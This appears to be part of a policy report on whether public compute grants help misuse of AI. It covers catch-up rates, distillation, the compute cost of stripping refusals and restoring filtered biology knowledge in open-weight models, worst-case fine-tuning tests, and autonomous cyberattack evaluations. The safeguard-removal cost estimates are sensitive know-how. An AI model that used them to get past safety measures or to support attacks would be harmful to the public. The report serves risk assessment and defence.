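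|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 9.8 years | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 32 H100s for 30 days | 23,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| A run of 10^24 FLOP | 930,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| UK AI Open Access, maximum | 1.4 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

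The rate of progress affects the lag much more than the size of the grant does. The largest British grant is 140 times the smallest route's maximum, but moving from the smaller to the larger shortens the lag by less than a rise in the rate of progress from 3× to 10× a year does. An error in *F* matters even less. If the largest run were four times as big as Grok 4's, the lag would grow by about 15 months at the slowest rate and four months at the fastest.

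These lags assume that the user spends the whole grant on one successful run. Someone who spends half of it on experiments and crashes will wait about eight months longer at 3× a year and two months longer at 60×. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and the grant stays the same size, the lag behind the newest model will grow each year by 1.5 years at the 3× rate and five months at the 60× rate.

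### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They measured performance by how well a language model predicts text, and considered only pretraining. The estimate is very uncertain, with an updated 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

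Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a similar rate from experiments. They trained small models with older and newer methods, measured how much compute each improvement saved, and projected the savings to larger runs. Their projection implies a total gain of about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, which is a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Another widely quoted figure from Gundlach, also threefold a year, is for the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it measures something different from the training estimates, though it nearly matches some of them.

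The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, he looked at the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to see how fast the minimum fell. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60-fold.

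Scher's method fits our question about public compute better than Ho and colleagues' does. It measures how quickly followers can reproduce a capability by any means, including better data and post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues measured progress in pretraining methods. But Scher's results are very noisy. The rate for individual scores ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some trend lines are based on only two or three models. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

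Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high rates. Scher removed both and still got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. His other doubts are harder to answer. Developers may train newer models more heavily for benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Still, Shah agreed that a threefold rate is too low for catching up.

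Scher and Shah made forecasts that could have settled part of this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used. The date has passed, but nobody seems to have scored the forecasts. Scoring them now would be difficult because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index.

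Ho (2026) reviews all these studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That seems a reasonable central estimate for now, since it includes post-training but gives less weight to the most extreme results. At that rate, the 32-chip user is 4.3 years behind the frontier, and the 80% interval gives a range of 2.5 to 14 years.

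GPT-4 is old enough to be a useful example for comparing the rates. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 840 times the 32-chip grant. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen threefold a year since its release in March 2023, the grant won't be enough to train an equally good model until spring 2029. If it has fallen tenfold a year, the grant has been enough since early 2026. Scher's data for scores near GPT-4's show a fall of 8.6-fold a year, which gives spring 2026. So someone could perhaps train a GPT-4 equivalent today on a routine academic allocation, at least as benchmarks measure it. But they would have to be among the most efficient developers in the world, because Scher's trend lines follow only the most compute-efficient models.

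### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these lags rest on the assumption that an improvement in methods saves the same share of compute in small and huge runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is often false. Their most important case is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's saving over the LSTM kept growing with scale. Ho reports from their results that it needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth in runs of 3 × 10^16.

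The second big improvement was a correction in 2022 to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that this correction makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the compute needed at frontier scale by a factor of ten or more. Together, the two improvements account for most of the 21,400-fold gain. If everyone had kept training runs at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or a doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. At that rate, the 32-chip user would be more than 15 years behind.

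That is too pessimistic for most allocations. The example grant is 25,000 times larger than 10^18 FLOP, so its user gets much of the benefit of both improvements. Mixture-of-experts designs like Motif's also work at this size. Forethought cites one estimate that they cut the compute needed sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another that they cut it 20-fold at 10^20. The estimate for very large runs is also shaky, because Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated by five orders of magnitude.

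The same problem could affect future improvements, though. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks works badly below a certain scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success. If so, a user with little compute can't copy some of the methods that matter most today, however well the frontier companies document them. By contrast, one paper Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts very large ones.

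A replication of GPT-2 gives an independent check for small training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight H100s (24 GPU-hours) and costs $73, about a six-hundredth of what GPT-2 cost. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years for better methods and data. That is slightly less than a twofold improvement a year, slower than any rate in the table. This is only one case, and GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but it suggests that very small runs have improved more slowly than the frontier.

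### Distillation

The fastest way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive discoveries, so the user only has to pay to copy them. Scher counts distilled models in his estimates because people who want to catch up will use whatever models exist. Some of Epoch AI's estimates try to leave them out, which is one reason the rates differ.

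Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen models. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the distilled models needed orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than other models with the same score. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, they needed several times less.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
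|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its teacher's skill at mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Distillation seems to work better for narrow skills than for those that require broad knowledge. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut compute severalfold across a wide range of tasks, though probably not tenfold, and doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could ever keep all of the teacher's abilities.

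A small public grant easily covers training a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough. Training on that many takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 700 GPU-hours, which is 3% of the 32-chip grant. The user must start from a pretrained model, but can download one for free.

Distillation from an open-weight model won't usually take the user past the open frontier, because the user could have downloaded the teacher instead. It mostly produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. To get ahead of the best open models this way, the user would have to collect outputs from a better closed model, which closed developers try to prevent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs for distillation, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Someone with a public allocation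 would find it harder to get the data unnoticed than to train on it, since the training needs little compute.

### How the formula compares with real models

Motif 3 was much closer to the frontier than the formula predicts. Its pretraining took about 10^24 FLOP, which should have put it 1.5 to 5.7 years behind, but it was probably between half a year and a year behind. The compute needed to reach a given capability would have to fall 500-fold a year to explain even a one-year lag, which is faster than almost any serious estimate.

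Most of the mismatch probably comes from the value of *F*. It should be the training compute of the model that Motif 3 matched, but nobody knows which model that was, and it needn't have been the largest training run. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and estimates that other leading models of 2025 used less compute, including 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. If *F* was 5 × 10^25, the predicted lag falls to 1.7 years at 10× and one year at 60×.

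*C* is also too low because it leaves out experiments and post-training, which took most of Motif's chip time. Counting all of that time would cut the prediction by about another ten months at 10× a year, but that would overcorrect, since frontier developers also do a lot of work that isn't counted. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from Motif's synthetic training data and from benchmark scores that may overstate its ability.

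Other strong open models show the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which at 10× a year puts it 1.9 years behind Grok 4's run, yet Epoch AI finds that the best open models trailed closed ones by only four months in early 2026. Apertus took slightly more compute than Kimi, so the formula gives it almost the same lag. For Apertus, that estimate is about right or even too short, since the model seems to have been at least two years behind.

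The formula is therefore a poor guide to what any one developer will achieve. With the largest run as *F*, it greatly overstates the lag of an expert team that uses the best public data and methods. A first-time user with 23,000 GPU-hours is more like the Swiss team than like Moonshot, and has neither its engineers nor its budget. If that user trains from scratch, they will probably be more than four years behind. They would do far better to download a model that is less than a year behind, and their lag would then depend on what they can add to it.

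### Who reaches dangerous capabilities first

Even if small users always catch up eventually, a subsidy may affect safety by changing when they do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why that timing matters. They start with the performance that a developer can buy with a given amount of money, which rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

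This progress has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well. Large developers will therefore usually be the first to reach capabilities that take a lot of compute, including dangerous ones. By the time a small company can build a model that finds serious software flaws, the leaders will have had one for a while and may have reached a more dangerous capability. The gap can widen, since the leaders have increased their spending faster than everyone else.

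Heim and Pilz call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many groups a "critical period". In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, they argue that leading developers should use this period to warn governments and build defences. These developers might use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well in biology, where attacking may be much easier than defending. Defenders lose the critical period if a leading developer releases its model's parameters.

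A compute subsidy shortens the critical period for the people who receive it. Moving a user from the 32-chip grant to the largest British one brings any given capability forward by 3.7 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, 1.8 years at 10× and one year at 60×. The faster algorithms improve, the less time a subsidy saves its users. But fast progress also leaves defenders less time, and a few months may matter more to them than a year would if progress were slow.

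An important exception to this argument is that some dangerous models may not need much compute. Heim and Pilz give the example of a specialised model that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host, which could help someone develop a biological weapon. A small research group could build such a model before any large AI company had reason to, leaving no critical period in which to prepare.

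## How much compute does it take to make an open-weight model hazardous?

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes almost no compute, and restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data has cost less than $100 in tests. Making a model much more dangerous than it was at release is harder. OpenAI tried this on its own open model, simulating an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on chips, and the altered model stayed below the level that the company treats as dangerous. How hazardous an altered model becomes seems to depend mostly on which model the attacker starts from.

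Nearly all of this evidence comes from proxies for dangerous skills, such as biology questions, medical texts and hacking exercises. A higher score makes harm more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack.

### Removing refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that undoing that training takes negligible compute. Most people wouldn't need to undo it themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and any that are shared can be reused. A compute grant therefore makes no practical difference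 to who can get a model that doesn't refuse.

A model's knowledge and skills limit how dangerous it can be without refusals, so a weak model like Apertus is not very dangerous. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability in larger models. The same trivial effort to remove them will probably add more with each generation of open models.

### Restoring filtered knowledge

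Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how durable this defence is in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on data without material related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and did not visibly reduce performance in other subjects.

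The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the comparison withstood. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the amount of training needed to recover what the filter removed.

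The attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, by the formula in the first section). An H100 at 30% utilisation delivers about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the attack would take roughly a dozen H100-hours and cost $32 to $41 at October's prices. This is consistent with the recorded time of about 17 hours for four such runs on two H200s. Maiwald and colleagues calculate from that time that a full run needs close to 10 GPU-hours and $50.

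The best defence of 2025 therefore held until an attacker had used about 0.06% as much compute as was used to train the model. The smallest British grant would be enough to run the attack more than 800 times. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very many, and that anyone who can manage a short fine-tuning run could do a much longer one at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder to get than compute. The creators of the fairly harmless biology material used in the test reported spending over $200,000 on it and related datasets. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to obtain suitable data. If so, data would cost several hundred times as much as compute, and a compute grant would not cover it. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into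 such data relates to what a model learns from it.

Filtering also has a gap unrelated to compute, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The model probably adds less in that case, because a person who can find the information could also read it.

### Larger models and newer defences

The same attack on a larger model would take more compute. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, it would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, or some 60 H100-hours. The main obstacle is getting enough connected chips, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to be spread across many at once, even for a short job. Tse and colleagues think this means the risk from the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Since connected chips were hard to rent for short jobs in 2026, access to a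 public cluster could help an attacker more than the small number of GPU-hours suggests.

Researchers have since made filtering more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

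The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine, not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach the model medicine afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured this for a new defence, which filters the data and also trains the model, at regular intervals, to get worse at medical text. (Jaggi is also one of the leaders of Apertus.) With filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. With the new defence, it needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many.

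This increases the compute needed from about 2 seconds on one H100 to about 40 seconds. The defence was stronger in larger models, and undoing it took more than five times as many tokens for the largest model as for the smallest, which had 113 million parameters. If that trend continued up to a trillion parameters, undoing the defence would take around 400 million tokens and 2,300 H100-hours, or $6,000 to $8,000. Extrapolating a thousandfold is very speculative, but even this estimate fits within a small public grant.

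The number of tokens needed depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text well, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. That is probably one reason their figures for filtering alone differ by a factor of 3,000. Even after much longer fine-tuning, models with the new defence were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, so the 40-second figure may somewhat understate the defence.

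None of these defences can make a model permanently safe. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Some of the research on safeguards runs on public compute. O'Brien and colleagues used Britain's Isambard cluster to attack the filtered models, and Maiwald and colleagues used Isambard-AI.

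### Adding skill: the gpt-oss test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger of the two models as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but can't train such a model from scratch.

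At October's lower rental price, $1 million buys about 365,000 H100-hours. At 30% utilisation, these would deliver 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 30,000 times as much as the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. Only a large public grant would supply this much compute.

OpenAI's danger threshold is "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model, which was below this threshold, served as a comparison.

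In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for this. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Using more compute for each answer, by taking the most common of repeated replies, didn't help.

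The budget produced almost no improvement in hacking. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses more than a lack of hacking knowledge: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on good approaches.

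They also estimated that the model would solve about 75% of the professional exercises if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for an intruder trying to go unnoticed.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores on most biology tests. They judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

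OpenAI was testing its own product, and the test could have missed some of what an attacker might achieve. The training data was small and patchy, the software around the model was simple, and the team didn't try further pretraining to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. But few attackers have OpenAI's training methods. The team also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do.

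The study is good evidence that a large compute budget couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous by OpenAI's standard. It also shows that filtering doesn't always work as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training, but this had no clear effect on its biology scores.

### Stronger starting models

Open models have improved a lot since gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as close to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability as close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

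Kimi K3, a later open model from Moonshot, is even better at hacking. CAISI reports that it scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. British and American government testers also had it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

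Waiting a year and downloading a newer model thus seems to have improved an attacker's hacking ability more than a seven-figure fine-tuning budget did in 2025. The two sets of tests differ, but that probably doesn't fully explain why the fine-tuned model completed no network attack without hints while the newer model got halfway through a long one.

It is much less clear how much a million dollars of fine-tuning would add to Kimi K3. If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, fine-tuning might add more to a model with fewer of them. It might also add less, because Kimi K3's developer has already taught it many of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing of open models as uncommon and notes that researchers still don't know how to do it rigorously. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence about today's open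 models.

Some developers now delay releasing the weights that let anyone alter their models. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first had GLM-5.3 tested by vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and finally published the weights. Thinking Machines, the American start-up behind the Inkling models, also favours staged releases, and says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but doesn't make the model more expensive to alter once its weights are public.

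### Biological design models

Some hazards could come from models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences, was the largest such model when it came out. It has up to 40 billion parameters, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says its developers trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. With nucleotides in place of tokens, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as Motif 3's pretraining. NVIDIA supplied 2,000 H100s through a commercial cloud, but all of Isambard-AI could do the same work in about 16 days. As a safeguard, the developers left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested a similar safeguard in protein models that they trained themselves, with up to 3 billion parameters.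 Undoing it took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost under $80, though the cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. They stress that their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins, not whether it helps anyone cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two.

### Hazards at each scale

A grant makes the most difference between about 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, where the compute costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Intensive fine-tuning and training a new model as good as Motif 3 both fall in this range. OpenAI's study is the only direct evidence here about fine-tuning for misuse, and it found little gain in hacking and a limited gain in biology.

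With at least about 10^25 FLOP of public compute, a first-rate team could train a general-purpose model that rivals the best open-weight models, but an attacker could simply download one of those existing models instead.

In the table, a small grant is up to about 50,000 GPU-hours and a large one is up to 2 million. The GPU-hours are based on H100s at an assumed 30% utilisation. Each row describes what a skilled user could plausibly do, even if someone with harmful intent wouldn't need a grant to do it.

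| Training FLOP | H100-hours | Plausible hazard | Evidence | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 9 | Restoring filtered knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model | O'Brien and colleagues tested this directly, with a harmless substitute | Small grant |
| 10^20 | 93 | Restoring filtered knowledge in a model with tens of billions of active parameters | Calculated from the 7-billion-parameter result | Small grant |
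| 10^21 | 930 | Copying a narrow skill from a strong open model into one that is cheaper to run | DeepSeek did this for mathematics; no test with a harmful skill | Small grant |
| 10^22 | 9,300 | Training a small protein model without safeguards | Maiwald and colleagues trained models of about this size; the link to real harm is unknown | Small grant |
| 10^23 | 93,000 | Fine-tuning an open model for a dangerous skill on a moderate budget | No direct test; probably achieves less than the same work at 10^24 | Large grant |
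| 10^24 | 930,000 | Intensive fine-tuning by experts, or a biological model about half the scale of Evo 2 | gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold in the test by Wallace and colleagues | Large grant |
| 10^25 | 9.3 million | A new general model that could attack weakly defended networks | Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and its successor Kimi K3 has this ability | Whole machine: Isambard-AI for ten weeks |
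| 10^26 | 93 million | A new general model with the hazards of a leading closed model from 2025 | Epoch AI's compute estimates for those models; only an expert team could match them | Whole machine: JUPITER for over five months |

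## Which criminals and terrorists are held back by a lack of compute?

Very few criminals and terrorists seem to be held back by a lack of compute. Fraudsters need little of it, most cybercriminals lack skill, and the best-known terrorist attempt to build biological weapons failed in the laboratory. Compute may start to matter for attackers who run many AI agents at once, since each agent adds to their inference costs.

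| Actor | Main bottleneck | What more compute would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters and propagandists | Data and access, such as stolen accounts and victims' details | Almost nothing |
| Cybercriminals | Skill, though AI is making this less of an obstacle | More attempts, once open models can attack well-defended networks alone |
| Terrorist groups | Skill and materials, then secrecy | Little, with a possible exception for biological design |
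| Lone attackers | Skill and materials | Little, since public chatbots already offer advice |
| University insiders | Intent, which hardly any of them have | Free inference for the rare person who means harm |

### Fraud and disinformation

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much compute four kinds of campaign would need. Puri works at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and based each campaign on real events:

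- In 2015, criminals posing as employees of the network equipment maker Ubiquiti obtained over $46 million in wire transfers.
- Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks.
- DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.
- Phone scammers have used cloned voices to impersonate people their victims know.

Puri measured how much computation an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, does to produce one piece of text, image or speech, and multiplied this by the size of the campaign. The simulation varied the number and length of the messages and the size of the text model, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover steps the simulation left out, such as researching the victims. Even so, ten V100s were enough for any of the campaigns. Puri says they would cost a few thousand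 dollars second-hand.

A rough calculation supports this. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. One H100 at 30% utilisation could do that in about half an hour. A single user generating text rarely reaches 30%, but even at 3% the job would take less than six hours.

The simulation covers only the production of content. Puri assumed that the phishing attacker already had access to corporate email accounts, which may well be the hardest part of the fraud. The simulation also leaves out fine-tuning a voice model on recordings of a particular person, which some scams require. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns, although in one experiment open models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. It's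 also unclear how much the Brexit accounts influenced voters, so an attacker who matches their output may not achieve much.

These gaps make the campaigns look easier than they are, but a compute grant wouldn't supply most of what's missing, such as email accounts and victims' phone numbers. Even if the campaigns needed models ten times larger, a fraudster could rent a server with eight H100s for less than $30 an hour.

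### What a cyberattack costs

Compute is now a minor expense for some difficult parts of a cyberattack. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes to produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, and a victim would have had to click only once.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed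 a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Real attacks on such networks would probably cost more. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Criminals can't switch off the safeguards, because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so they would need an equally good open model. If the best open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one could appear by early summer 2027, though open models may not keep up with the latest jumps in hacking ability.

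At the lower rental price from October, $168 would pay for about 61 H100-hours. This conversion is rough because OpenAI's prices include a profit margin and an open model might need more or less compute for the same job. But it suggests that a single attack would use a tiny part of even a small public grant, and that most criminals could easily pay for that compute themselves.

### What attackers use now

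Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, reports that open-weight models speed up expert attackers' work but can't yet run a fully automated campaign for anyone who asks. It describes an investigation by OALABS Research into one hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both models run on computers that their developers control, so the hacker didn't need any AI chips.

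In an assessment of threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was almost certain that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It thought only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

In November 2026, the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals originally designed this kind of software to test defences. It works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human, and it costs little to run at scale. Its activity is also conspicuous,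 so defenders can easily detect it for now. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought standard precautions would stop nearly everything it had seen.

Political attackers use similar tools. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

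None of these accounts describes an attacker who struggled to find chips. They are not conclusive, because agencies rarely hear about attacks that someone abandoned for lack of compute. Still, a small group can use strong models through resold access, without renting a cluster or passing a provider's checks.

### Would compute have helped Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed at least 13 people. It is the most useful historical case because it had money, trained scientists and several years to work. It reportedly spent about $30 million on a factory meant to make tonnes of sarin. That much money would rent about 11 million H100-hours at October's lower price, nearly twice what the main Apertus run used. A similar group today wouldn't need a government to pay for its compute, though it might have trouble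 finding a provider.

The cult's biological programme failed. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they came from a harmless vaccine strain. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin failed too, and nobody is sure exactly why. The chemical programme did better because the cult had a capable chemist, but the factory never worked as planned. The sarin used in the subway attack was impure because the cult made it in a hurry, expecting a police raid. The cult was therefore held back mainly by a lack of skill and materials in biology, and by engineering problems and the need for secrecy in chemistry.

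More compute would have made no difference in the 1990s, when there were no models to run on it. A good modern model might have recognised the problem with the anthrax strain, which could have changed the outcome, but such advice takes very little compute. Generating 10 million tokens of answers, about 75 books' worth, on a model with 37 billion active parameters takes 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Even at 3% utilisation, that is about seven H100-hours, or around $20. A group would run out of time to read and test the advice long before it used all the compute it could afford.

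The benefit of such advice is less certain. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks similar to steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold rise in success with AI, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

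Models help much more with written work. When Scale AI, SecureBio and other researchers gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, the novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory study suggests that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. Both studies are somewhat dated, though. The best open models of late 2026 are better than anything the laboratory group could use, and might be better at explaining why an experiment went wrong.

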